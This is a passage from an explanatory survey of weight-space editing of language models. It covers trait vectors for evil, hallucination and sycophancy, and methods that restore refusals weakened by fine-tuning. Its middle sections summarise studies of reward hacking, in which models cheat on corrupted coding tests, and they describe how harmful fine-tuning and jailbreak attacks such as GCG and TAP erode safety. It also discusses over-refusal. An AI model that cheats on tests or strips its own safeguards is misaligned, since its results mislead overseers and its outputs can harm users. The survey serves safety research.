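3. Run the model on the remaining answers, average its activations over each group, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is the steering vector s.
4. For each weight matrix W to be edited, estimate the average input μ and compute the singular value decomposition W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. The vectors vᵢ are input directions, and σᵢ measures how strongly the matrix responds to each.
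5. Compute q = Σ sign(μ·vᵢ) σᵢvᵢ and replace W with W + αsqᵀ, where α is the scaling coefficient.

The matrix sqᵀ has rank one, the lowest rank a change can have. For an input x, it changes the output by α(q·x)s, which always lies along the steering vector. The signs in step 5 ensure that the average input is pushed towards the trait, because q·μ = Σ σᵢ|μ·vᵢ| cannot be negative. But the size of the push depends on the input, and an unusual input could be pushed away from the trait. Ordinary steering, by contrast, adds the same vector every time. A later section discusses the claim that a LoRA change can act as a constant steering vector.

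The construction also gives sqᵀ the same size as W, where size is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A coefficient of 0.04 therefore changes each edited matrix by 4% of its size.

Its most useful property for arithmetic is linearity. For two traits with steering vectors s₁ and s₂,

βs₁qᵀ + γs₂qᵀ = (βs₁ + γs₂)qᵀ

so adding the weight changes is the same as adding the steering vectors and converting the sum. This holds exactly only if both traits use the same μ, and hence the same q. Perin and colleagues estimated μ separately for each trait, which makes it approximate in practice. The equation also describes the output of a single matrix. The later layers aren't linear, so it takes an experiment to find out whether two traits will actually appear together.

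### Turning traits up

Perin and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a similar model from Alibaba. They asked 20 questions per trait without telling the model to show the trait, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers from 0 to 100. Their control tasks were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Each cell gives the trait score, MMLU accuracy and GSM8K accuracy, in that order.

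| Trait added | Original | Activation steering | Training-free vector | Task vector | Contrastive vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0.0 / 68.3 / 77.1 | 14.1 / 67.3 / 75.8 | 63.3 / 68.3 / 76.4 | 95.6 / 65.2 / 60.0 | 90.7 / 67.8 / 74.5 |
| Llama, hallucination | 17.0 / 68.3 / 77.1 | 61.5 / 67.4 / 73.1 | 98.6 / 68.1 / 73.4 | 94.5 / 65.8 / 76.4 | 99.1 / 63.3 / 36.1 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 3.6 / 68.3 / 77.1 | 63.9 / 67.3 / 75.4 | 94.6 / 68.2 / 74.5 | 89.6 / 65.9 / 76.0 | 87.1 / 67.9 / 77.4 |
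| Qwen, evil | 0.0 / 71.8 / 78.5 | 8.6 / 71.8 / 78.3 | 62.0 / 71.8 / 79.5 | 74.5 / 71.8 / 74.3 | 65.6 / 71.8 / 76.7 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 11.5 / 71.8 / 78.5 | 89.0 / 71.9 / 71.6 | 99.8 / 70.7 / 74.2 | 74.0 / 71.5 / 79.5 | 100.0 / 71.4 / 63.8 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 4.4 / 71.8 / 78.5 | 90.5 / 71.6 / 75.7 | 89.8 / 71.8 / 77.5 | 60.1 / 71.6 / 78.2 | 91.0 / 71.7 / 63.8 |

The plain "evil" vector made Llama the most malicious, raising its score from 0 to 95.6, but it also cut GSM8K accuracy from 77.1% to 60.0%. The contrastive vector reached nearly the same score and lowered GSM8K accuracy by less than three points, as expected if the subtraction cancels unrelated learning. But for hallucination, the contrastive vector more than halved Llama's GSM8K accuracy, while the plain vector hardly affected it.

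How the experimenters chose the coefficients probably explains some of this damage. For each method, they picked the settings with the highest trait score that kept the average coherence rating at 70 or above. This rule did not protect maths performance, whereas Ilharco and colleagues had capped the loss on the control task itself. The experimenters also trained the contrastive models only briefly, with small steps, and then multiplied the resulting vectors by factors of 4 to 18, extrapolating far beyond the changes made in training.

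The training-free vector lowered MMLU and GSM8K scores the least overall, but its "evil" answers only just met the coherence threshold, at 70.6 on Llama and 70.9 on Qwen. Perin and colleagues also found that middling average trait scores, such as about 63 for evil, tended to come from a mix of prompts, some of which drew out the trait strongly and others barely at all. The edit may change how many prompts draw out the trait more than how strongly it appears in each answer.

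Activation steering was the weakest method on Llama, but it acted on only one layer, while the training-free edits covered between 6 and 17 layers. In a fairer comparison, Perin and colleagues applied both methods to layer 16 alone and tried a range of coefficients. The weight edit still produced more of the trait at the same MMLU accuracy. They credit this to storing the change in the weights, but that mostly restates the result, and the input-dependent push described above might be the actual cause.

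### Turning traits down

The unedited models hardly show these traits, so Perin and colleagues had to bring them out before testing suppression. They preceded each question with one of five system prompts that call for the trait. They then reversed the sign of the vectors from the first test and kept the same coefficients. Each cell again shows the trait score, MMLU and GSM8K.

| Trait subtracted | Original, told to show the trait | Activation steering | Training-free vector | Task vector | Contrastive vector |
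|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 / 68.3 / 77.1 | 58.7 / 68.7 / 74.9 | 0.5 / 68.3 / 76.7 | 8.6 / 67.6 / 75.9 | 1.6 / 68.4 / 77.2 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 / 68.3 / 77.1 | 79.1 / 67.2 / 77.3 | 1.9 / 68.5 / 78.5 | 26.0 / 67.4 / 75.6 | 3.3 / 64.2 / 0.3 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 / 68.3 / 77.1 | 53.7 / 68.1 / 76.3 | 14.6 / 68.4 / 77.0 | 32.3 / 67.0 / 76.7 | 24.9 / 68.0 / 77.6 |
| Qwen, evil | 69.9 / 71.8 / 78.5 | 12.8 / 71.6 / 78.3 | 0.2 / 71.5 / 77.6 | 24.5 / 71.7 / 79.7 | 0.0 / 70.9 / 15.7 |
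| Qwen, hallucination | 79.9 / 71.8 / 78.5 | 38.6 / 71.0 / 74.3 | 0.1 / 69.7 / 72.6 | 33.7 / 71.9 / 76.7 | 0.0 / 71.4 / 74.6 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 / 71.8 / 78.5 | 10.9 / 71.5 / 75.6 | 3.1 / 71.7 / 78.7 | 10.5 / 71.7 / 79.8 | 5.8 / 71.4 / 80.4 |

Suppressing hallucination in Llama with the contrastive vector left GSM8K accuracy at 0.3%. MMLU accuracy fell only to 64.2%, so the model had kept most of its knowledge. MMLU only requires choosing between given options, while GSM8K requires a written solution that ends in a number. Because the edit targeted making things up, it may also have made the model avoid committing to an answer. It may instead have damaged the model's ability to carry a calculation through, and these scores aren't enough to tell which. One control task is too few, since checking only MMLU would have made this edit look fairly harmless.

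The test measures how well an edited model resists an order to be evil, which is different from reducing a fault the model shows unprompted. Perin and colleagues also tested for an unprompted fault, siding with the user's stated opinions. Subtracting the training-free sycophancy vector from Llama lowered its score from 95.3 to 92.1 on questions about language research, from 91.2 to 88.2 on philosophy and from 83.5 to 75.3 on politics. The same vector had cut sycophancy from 92.1 to 14.6 when the model was told to be sycophantic. On Qwen, the politics score didn't fall. They conclude that the edits are robust outside the original questions. Most scores moved in the right direction, but the effects are small for the fault developers would most like to fix, everyday agreement with users.

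### Several traits at once

To suppress all three traits together, Perin and colleagues added up the three weight changes, or the three steering vectors, and subtracted the sum. The results for Llama were:

| Llama, all three subtracted | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, told to show the trait | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 68.3 | 77.1 |
| Activation steering | 17.1 | 56.2 | 28.3 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
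| Training-free vectors | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 68.4 | 79.2 |
| Task vectors | 0.3 | 44.7 | 6.2 | 59.6 | 32.9 |
| Contrastive vectors | 0.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 61.4 | 1.5 |

The training-free vectors combined best by a wide margin, but combining them lowered coherence on the sycophancy questions to 61, from 90 with the sycophancy vector alone. This drop did not show up in either control task. On Qwen, the combined vectors suppressed all three traits to below 1 but lowered GSM8K from 78.5% to 69.6%.

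The vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination may not control their traits separately. On Llama, subtracting only the hallucination vector reduced the evil score from 95.4 to 26.2 and the sycophancy score from 92.1 to 50.6. On Qwen, it reduced the evil score to 0.02, slightly lower than subtracting the evil vector did. Subtracting a vector would produce this pattern if it made the model ignore any instruction to misbehave.

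Activation steering has the same problem, and training-free vectors inherit it because they are built from steering vectors. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Prompting a model to follow one framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, but the two vectors moved both scores alike. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that vectors for five traits of AI agents, including autonomy, persistence and deference, all had the same main effect: the model acted more on its own and asked the user less. A fair test of a trait vector would therefore compare it with vectors for related traits as well as a random vector.

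Sun and colleagues tried the hardest combination, setting all five personality traits at once, by merging five vectors in each of the 32 possible patterns of high and low. The average correlation between the intended and measured strength of a trait fell to 0.58, and applying DARE to the vectors raised it to 0.65. Describing the desired personality in the prompt gave 0.83. When they judged the models by word choice in a short self-description, the two approaches scored about the same, at 0.30 with DARE and 0.29 with prompts. Instruction-following got worse once the five coefficients added up to more than 2. The overlap between vectors is one form of interference, which a later section covers.

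*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested steering vectors for 53 traits in two openly available models. All nine traits linked to working as an agent, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were already so strong that steering barely raised them. One of the models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any evil examples, so the usual method produced no vector for that trait. Zeng and colleagues instead took the vector from a fine-tuned variant of the same model. The training-free method also requires the model to act out the trait, while an ordinary task vector can be trained on text from any source.

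### From answers to conduct

The evidence that weight vectors control character traits comes from questionnaire-style prompts, mostly with another model scoring the answers. A model's descriptions of itself may poorly predict its behavior. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which steered activations rather than weights, found that a model's rhetoric and its strategy could diverge in strategic games.

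Some studies of activation steering do test conduct. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. They gave Qwen3.5-27B coding problems with deliberately corrupted tests, which it could pass only by cheating. It cheated 27% of the time. The best steering vector reduced this to 0%, and the model solved 82% of the uncorrupted problems, up from 75%. Prompting the model with rules against cheating reduced the cheating rate to 2%, so steering had only a small advantage here. Meek and colleagues expect such rules to become less effective in long sessions.

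*Breaking Bad* (2026) both raised and lowered how often a model cheated. On a task where the model cheated 41% of the time, adding a vector for the sense that the task is going badly raised the rate to 75%, and doubling the vector's strength raised it to 87%. On another task, where the rate started at 97%, subtracting the vector lowered it steadily. At moderate strengths, the vector changed how long the model kept trying honest fixes before it cheated.

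An obvious experiment would be to use Perin and colleagues' construction to turn steering vectors like these into weight edits. Weight edits may combine better than steering vectors, which is why *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives steering vectors from weight changes so that several can act together. But a weight edit could not reproduce one of Meek and colleagues' techniques, which corrects the activations only when they pass a threshold.

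Another approach uses a trait's weights during training to prevent the model from learning that trait. In *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, researchers from the Center on Long-Term Risk first train a LoRA to carry an unwanted trait. They attach it to the model, freeze it, and train a second LoRA on data that teaches both a useful skill and the unwanted trait. Because the first LoRA already supplies the trait, training pushes the second LoRA less towards learning it. They then remove the first LoRA and keep the second. Across nine setups, this suppressed unwanted traits better on average than the alternatives, but it also weakened wanted ones, and results varied so much between setups that the size of the advantage is uncertain. The researchers haven't studied the method's effect on reinforcement learning, in which models typically pick up reward hacking.

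## Can safety lost in fine-tuning be added back?

Much of it can, at least in the fairly small models researchers have tested. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *LANGUAGE MODELS ARE HOMER SIMPSON!*, added one vector, made from 100 harmful answers, to fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. This cut unsafe answers by nearly two-thirds in the versions fine-tuned with LoRA and by four-fifths in those that had full fine-tuning. Other teams then found that the same method could erase most of what the fine-tuning had taught. Later methods try to restore refusals without that loss.

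### How harmless training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning a chat model for some other purpose tends to make it refuse fewer dangerous requests, even if the new data contains nothing harmful. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 everyday instructions and answers, and then gave it harmful requests in 11 categories. The share of replies without a standard refusal phrase rose from 3% to 87%.

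That figure overstates the harm, because a reply that doesn't refuse can still be useless to a criminal. The average harmfulness score, rated by GPT-4 from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), rose from 1.06 to 2.25. Fine-tuning on 100 deliberately harmful examples raised it to 4.66. The damage depends on the data and the model. Training on 1,000 dialogue summaries raised the non-refusal rate only to 10%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost about three points when trained on Alpaca at an ordinary learning rate.

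One plausible reason for the loss is that such datasets contain no refusals. Training rewards the model for answering and does nothing to preserve the weights that make it refuse.

### The equation behind RESTA

Bhardwaj and colleagues call their method RESTA ("restoring safety through task arithmetic"). It assumes that the damage has a simple form. Let θ_ideal be the weights of a model that has learned the new task and stayed as safe as before. Nobody has this model. Let δ_safe be the safety vector, the weight difference between a safety-aligned model and an unsafe counterpart. The weights that fine-tuning actually produces are then

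θ_ft = θ_ideal − λδ_safe

Here λ is the unknown amount of safety lost, and not the scaling coefficient as in earlier formulas. The scaling coefficient is now γ. Adding γ times the safety vector gives

θ_ft + γδ_safe = θ_ideal − (λ − γ)δ_safe

so the repair is exact when γ equals λ, and otherwise leaves an error of (λ − γ) safety vectors.

Suppose a model has two weights, whose ideal values are 1.00 and 2.00, and the safety vector is (0.40, −0.20). If fine-tuning subtracts 0.6 of the safety vector (λ = 0.6), the weights become 0.76 and 2.12. Adding back half the safety vector gives 0.96 and 2.02, which is a tenth of a safety vector short of the ideal. If λ is 0.2, fine-tuning produces 0.92 and 2.04, and adding half the safety vector gives 1.12 and 1.94. This overshoots the ideal by 0.3 safety vectors and might make the model more cautious than it was originally.

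Since λ is unknown, researchers have to choose γ by testing. The equation also holds only if all the damage lies along one line. If fine-tuning weakened refusals in some other way, adding the vector could still increase refusals by adding something new, but the original damage would remain.

### Making the vector from harmful answers

An obvious way to get a safety vector is to subtract the pre-trained model from the chat model. But alignment training teaches helpfulness along with safety, so the difference contains both. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead made an unsafe twin of the chat model by fine-tuning it on harmful questions with helpful answers. The twin is still helpful, so the difference between the two models should mostly reflect safety:

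δ_safe = θ_chat − θ_harm

Substituting this into the repair gives

θ_ft + γδ_safe = θ_ft − γ(θ_harm − θ_chat)

Adding safety is therefore the same operation as subtracting harm, and RESTA is a case of negation. Unlike in the toxicity experiments, the researchers make the harm vector from one model and subtract it from another. Making the vector takes little data, since 100 examples are enough to make a chat model unsafe.

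The examples came from CATQA, a test that Bhardwaj and colleagues built from the lists of prohibited uses published by OpenAI and Meta. Its 550 questions cover 11 categories of harm, each with five subcategories of ten questions. They put these questions to Llama-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca, used GPT-4 to identify the unsafe answers, and sampled 100 of them across the categories. The vector was therefore made partly from the test questions, so results on other benchmarks are more informative than those on CATQA.

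### Results on Llama-2

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five datasets: general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, programming tasks, and school maths problems. They did this once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, and made a separate safety vector for each. They applied DARE to the fine-tuning changes with a drop rate of 30%, then added the safety vector with γ = 0.5. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged unsafe, averaged over the five datasets.

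| Benchmark | Original chat model | LoRA, before and after repair | Full fine-tuning, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATQA | 2.2 | 33.6 → 12.2 | 22.2 → 4.3 |
| HarmfulQA | 1.5 | 18.2 → 5.4 | 10.6 → 2.2 |
| AdversarialQA | 1.5 | 29.7 → 8.6 | 16.5 → 3.7 |
| DangerousQA | 1.5 | 7.8 → 1.4 | 5.7 → 1.2 |

(For full fine-tuning on the last two benchmarks, the paper's printed averages don't match its scores for the five datasets, so the table uses the averages of those scores.)

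The repair worked about as well on the three other benchmarks as on CATQA, so the overlap with the test questions doesn't explain the result. DARE contributed little. With DARE alone, the rate of unsafe answers on CATQA was 31.5% for LoRA and 22.0% for full fine-tuning, compared with 13.2% and 4.7% with the safety vector alone. The models trained with LoRA were still much less safe than the original after the repair. The worst was the programming model, which gave unsafe answers to 20% of CATQA questions, down from 46%.

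The vector also worked in other languages, but less well. On a Vietnamese translation of CATQA, LoRA fine-tuning on Chinese or English data raised the share of unsafe answers from 10.2% to an average of 53.6%, and adding the vector lowered it to 27.4%. On a Chinese translation, the share rose from 15.3% to 55.1% and then fell to 37.8%. The scores after adding the vector for full fine-tuning in Chinese match the Vietnamese LoRA scores to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error.

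With LoRA, the repair with DARE lowered scores on the five tasks by 1.1 points on average, roughly a quarter of the 4 or so points that fine-tuning had added. The Chinese model lost more than half of its gain. Fine-tuning had raised its score on a reasoning test from 61.4% to 65.0%, and the repair lowered it to 63.0%. With full fine-tuning, the average loss was close to zero.

### Larger losses in other hands

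Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, repeated RESTA on four chat models and got much worse results. Fine-tuning had raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on PubMedQA, a test of questions about biomedical research, from 55.2% to 72.6%, and RESTA lowered it to 57.1%. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the maths problems of GSM8K had risen from 54.6% to 77.0% and fell back to 56.3%. In both cases, RESTA removed more than 85% of the gain from fine-tuning. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, saw a still larger loss on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where accuracy at sorting questions from Yahoo Answers by topic fell from 63% to 25%.

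One likely reason is that γ = 0.5 adds a vector half the size of the change made by the harmful training, and that size varies between experiments. Longer training on more examples usually makes a larger change. Bhardwaj and colleagues used 100 examples, while Zhou and colleagues used 500. Djuhera and colleagues couldn't obtain the original examples and made their unsafe twins from two other datasets. A Llama-2 twin trained on one dataset gave unsafe answers to 38% of the questions in a harmfulness test called DirectHarm, while a twin trained on the other gave them to 94%. A published value of γ is therefore of little use without details of how the vector was made. Zhou's and Djuhera's teams were also testing RESTA as a rival to their own methods, so they had less reason to find its best settings.

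### Adding a smaller part of the vector

Leaving out changes unrelated to the trait should reduce the damage, as with toxicity vectors. In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) kept only the largest entries of a harm vector, as in the first step of TIES, and subtracted them from the model. They also made a steering vector from about 30 harmful questions, each paired with a harmful answer and a safe one. This vector is the main direction of the differences between the model's activations on the two versions. While the edited model runs, the method adds the vector to the activations at every layer, then rescales them to their previous length.

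They applied this to chat models with and without further fine-tuning. Two chat models had the following attack success rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions.

| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.8% | 61.0% |
| Whole harm vector subtracted | 21.7% | 63.1% |
| Largest entries subtracted | 12.9% | 39.8% |
| Steering only | 14.6% | 44.2% |
| Largest entries subtracted, plus steering | 6.2% | 24.2% |

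Subtracting the whole vector achieved nothing, which is odd given how well it worked in RESTA. Hazra and colleagues didn't search for good settings, so the difference may reflect the coefficient more than the trimming. Absolute rates are also hard to compare between papers. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 19.8% here but 1.5% on AdversarialQA in the RESTA experiments, even though the questions come from the same source.

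Trimming selects individual weights. LSSF selects directions instead, on the theory that safety depends on a few directions in each weight matrix. Zhou and colleagues ran the aligned model on 128 harmful questions paired with refusals and recorded the outputs of each matrix. A singular value decomposition of these outputs gives a list of directions, ordered by how much the outputs vary along each. They kept the leading directions, collected them in a matrix U, and added only the part of the safety vector that lies along them:

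θ_new = θ_ft + αUUᵀδ_safe

The method keeps more directions for matrices whose outputs spread over many of them. Let pᵢ be the share of the total variation along direction i, which is σᵢ² divided by the sum of the squared singular values. Each direction contributes −pᵢ log pᵢ to the entropy, a measure of how widely the variation spreads. The method adds directions until their combined contributions exceed a chosen fraction η of the total entropy. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the contributions are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23. The first direction supplies 31% of the total and the first two supply 71%, so a threshold of 70% keeps two.

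The results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct strongly favour LSSF. The first number in each cell is accuracy in the first two rows and BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for similarity to a reference answer, in the third. The second number is the percentage of AdvBench requests the model refused, so higher is safer.

| Fine-tuning task | Fine-tuned model | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news articles (LoRA) | 86% / 4 | 69% / 51 | 85% / 100 |
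| Sorting Yahoo questions (LoRA) | 63% / 4 | 25% / 33 | 64% / 100 |
| Medical answers (full fine-tuning) | 0.44 / 11 | 0.18 / 91 | 0.42 / 99 |

Zhou and colleagues also tested what the discarded part of the vector does. They trained Llama-3.1 on a dataset for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Its refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 87% to 98%, but its score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, fell from 81.7% to 35.0%. When they added only the low-rank part of that change to the original model, the refusal rate again reached 98% and the IFEval score was 81.9%. The discarded part therefore caused the damage and wasn't needed for the safety gain, though researchers dispute whether safety has its own subspace, as a later section explains.

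A refusal rate of 100% is only partly reassuring, because a model could reach it by refusing anything that sounds alarming. Testing how well the model sorts news articles wouldn't reveal this.

### Filtering the fine-tuning instead

Safe LoRA leaves the safety vector out of the sum and uses it to decide which fine-tuning changes to keep. Hsu and colleagues computed the difference V between the chat model and the pre-trained model for each weight matrix. They didn't need an unsafe twin, since developers of open models usually publish both versions. They then formed

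C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. For a LoRA update ΔW, the method measures the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW. If it falls below a threshold, CΔW replaces ΔW.

They describe C as a fast approximation to a projection onto the directions that alignment training changed, but it does something rather different. Write V = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Then

C = Σ (σᵢ² / ‖V‖) uᵢuᵢᵀ

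so C multiplies the part of the update along uᵢ by σᵢ²/‖V‖. A true projection would multiply it by 1 or 0. If V has singular values of 2 and 1, the factors are about 1.8 and 0.45. If V is ten times smaller, they are 0.18 and 0.045. In a matrix that alignment training changed only slightly, replacing ΔW with CΔW comes close to deleting the fine-tuning.

This may explain why Llama-2-7B-Chat returned to its original refusal rate when Hsu and colleagues applied C to every layer. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the model failed to refuse 96% of harmful requests. Applying C lowered that to 3.03%, exactly the original model's rate. Its conversation quality score was 6.34, compared with 6.31 for the original. Both results are what one would expect if the filter had removed the fine-tuning altogether. Removing all of it does no harm when the data was malicious, but a user who wants to keep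 a new skill needs a more selective repair.

When the 100 harmful examples were mixed with 1,000 dialogue summaries, the method used a threshold to choose which layers to change, and replaced the update in only 7 of them, about 11% of the total. Non-refusals fell from 45% to 9%, and the summary quality score fell from 50.7% to 49.8%. On the model trained on Alpaca, non-refusals fell from 87% to 7%.

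The selection test can't distinguish an update that exactly undoes the alignment training from one that repeats it, because reversing the sign of ΔW also reverses CΔW and leaves the cosine between them unchanged. The test can detect only updates that work in directions alignment training left alone, although Djuhera and colleagues, who also use it, describe a low score as a sign that an update is unrelated or opposed to safety. Perhaps ordinary fine-tuning rarely reverses alignment outright, in which case the flaw would matter little in practice.

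SafeMERGE uses the test to choose layers but repairs them differently. Djuhera and colleagues trained a second LoRA on up to 2,500 harmful requests paired with safe answers. They then replaced the fine-tuning update in each flagged layer with a weighted average of that update and the safety LoRA, usually giving the fine-tuning update 70 to 80% of the weight, and left the other layers unchanged. This table shows results after fine-tuning on GSM8K, with accuracy first and the percentage of unsafe answers on DirectHarm second. The last column shows results from mixing 2,500 safety examples into the fine-tuning data, without weight arithmetic.

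| | Original | Fine-tuned | RESTA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE | Safety data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 24.9 / 7.5 | 26.2 / 10.2 | 27.0 / 7.5 | 26.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 74.2 / 11.9 | 77.9 / 15.1 | 78.5 / 8.8 | 77.4 / 12.5 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 60.7 / 18.8 | 74.4 / 22.3 | 72.9 / 8.2 | 72.7 / 13.7 |
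| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 56.3 / 18.3 | 78.1 / 19.4 | 78.4 / 10.1 | 77.8 / 12.5 |

Among the repaired models, SafeMERGE's gave the fewest unsafe answers or tied for the fewest, and they kept their maths skill. On three of the four models, the result was safer than the original chat model, because the second LoRA adds safety training that the original never had. Choosing layers by direction also seems important. When the experimenters flagged layers by the size of the change instead, Llama-3.1's accuracy fell to 42.1% and its unsafe answers fell only to 17.4%. However, they chose the thresholds and weights using GSM8K accuracy and DirectHarm scores, so these figures show the method at its best.

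The last column shows that a developer who controls the training can do nearly as well by mixing in safety data. Hsu and colleagues reported that this barely helped on Alpaca, but they appear to have added only about ten safety examples to 50,000 records. Weight arithmetic is most useful when the training is already over, or when someone else did it. The next section covers a simpler repair for such cases, which is to average the fine-tuned model with the checkpoint it started from.

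### Writing the refusal direction into the weights

The methods so far need harmful training data, safety data or an unaligned version of the model. SPECTRA needs only the aligned model and some prompts. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, built on the finding that refusals in chat models depend largely on one direction in the activations. The method has three steps:

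1. Run the aligned model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other. This gives one candidate direction for each layer and token position. Choose the one whose removal does most to stop the model refusing harmful requests, provided that adding it can also trigger refusals of harmless ones. Call it r.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on harmful prompts and collect the inputs X to a weight matrix W in the chosen layer. Take the leading output directions U from a singular value decomposition of WX, and let Π = UUᵀ, which projects onto them.
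3. Replace W with W′ = W + αrrᵀΠW.

To see what this does, take an input x for which the unedited matrix gives the output h = Wx. The edited matrix gives

h′ = h + α(rᵀΠh)r

Like Perin and colleagues' training-free edits, the edit therefore acts like a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. This edit's strength is proportional to rᵀΠh, which measures how far the output already points towards refusal, counting only directions that are active on harmful prompts.

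Suppose outputs have two coordinates, r is (0.8, 0.6), Π keeps only the first coordinate, and α is 0.1. If the output h is (5, 0), rᵀΠh is 4, so the edit adds 0.4r. If h is (0, 5), the edit adds nothing. If h is (−5, 0), it subtracts 0.4r, which pushes the model away from refusing. So the edit amplifies an existing signal, and it depends on rᵀΠh being positive for harmful requests.

Chhabra and colleagues tested publicly available versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table shows attack success rates before and after the edit. The GCG attack searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. The TAP attack automatically rewrites the request until the model complies. The last column covers harmful requests from the field each model was fine-tuned for.

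| Model | Plain requests | GCG | TAP | Own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 0 → 0 | 31 → 6 | 22 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama-2, law | 0 → 0 | 66 → 43 | 58 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama-2, finance | 0 → 0 | 62 → 47 | 28 → 0 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 1 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma-2, finance | 21 → 0 | 66 → 1 | 8 → 10 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

The three Llama-2 models already refused every plain request, so the edit mainly improved their resistance to jailbreaks and to harmful requests in their own field. The edit worked better on Gemma-2, although TAP attacks succeeded slightly more often against the finance model.

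The best result concerns over-refusal. On 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, refusals rose by only 0.2 percentage points on average, and by 1.3 points at most. When Chhabra and colleagues applied SafeMERGE to the same models, refusals rose by 15 points on average, an increase that doesn't appear in SafeMERGE's own benchmarks. ROSI, a similar edit of the weights, raised refusals by 7.5 points, and adding a steering vector directly to the activations raised them by 94 points. However, Alpaca is an easy test because it contains few harmless requests that sound dangerous, the kind an overcautious model is most likely to refuse.

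The models largely kept their domain skills. Scores on two medical tests didn't change for either medical model, and scores on the law and finance tests rose or fell by no more than about three points. The Gemma-2 finance model, which gained the most safety, also lost the most general ability, dropping from 91% to 86% on a test of yes-or-no questions. In long conversations, its score for remembering earlier instructions fell from 29% to 13%, while the Gemma-2 medical model's rose from 10% to 24%. All the models scored badly on this test, so the changes may be mostly noise.

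It is less clear whether the gate is as selective as the theory suggests. Chhabra and colleagues call the edit low-rank, but Π kept 2,096 of the 4,096 output directions in two of the Llama-2 models and 3,096 in the third. A filter that keeps half to three-quarters of all directions can't be very selective by itself. On the medical Llama-2 model, they measured strong selectivity at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, and almost none four tokens earlier.

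The strength of the edit is also hard to interpret. If r had length 1 and there were no gate, the edit would multiply the output's component along r by 1 + α. For Gemma-2, α was 0.01, and it would be surprising if a 1% change in one layer cut GCG's success rate from 66% to 1%. The vector r is probably much longer than 1, in which case we can't judge the edit's strength from α without knowing r's length.

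The experiments also give some evidence about where in the model safety was lost. A fine-tuned model has its own refusal direction, which researchers can extract in the same way. Chhabra and colleagues inserted the aligned model's direction and the fine-tuned model's direction separately into the same layer of the medical Llama-2 model, without the gate. The aligned model's direction cut GCG's success from 31% to 4%, while the fine-tuned model's direction cut it only to 25%. They also found that the layer's output along the refusal direction was about a quarter smaller than before fine-tuning. Almost all of this loss came from weaker signals arriving from earlier layers rather than from changes to the layer's own weights.

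SPECTRA therefore compensates for the damage downstream instead of reversing it. Since restoring refusals evidently doesn't require recovering the ideal weights, the equation behind RESTA looks more like a useful simplification than a description of what fine-tuning does.

### Learning the correction

All these repairs use fixed formulas. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, instead trained neural networks to produce the correction. They made pairs of LoRAs in eight fields, such as medicine and chemistry, training one LoRA in each pair on data from the field alone and the other on the same data plus safety examples. The networks learned to turn the first LoRA's weights into weights close to the second's. Across seven models with up to 72 billion weights, this lowered the average attack success rate from about 70% to 13%, and answers to harmless questions stayed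 close to those of the unrepaired models.

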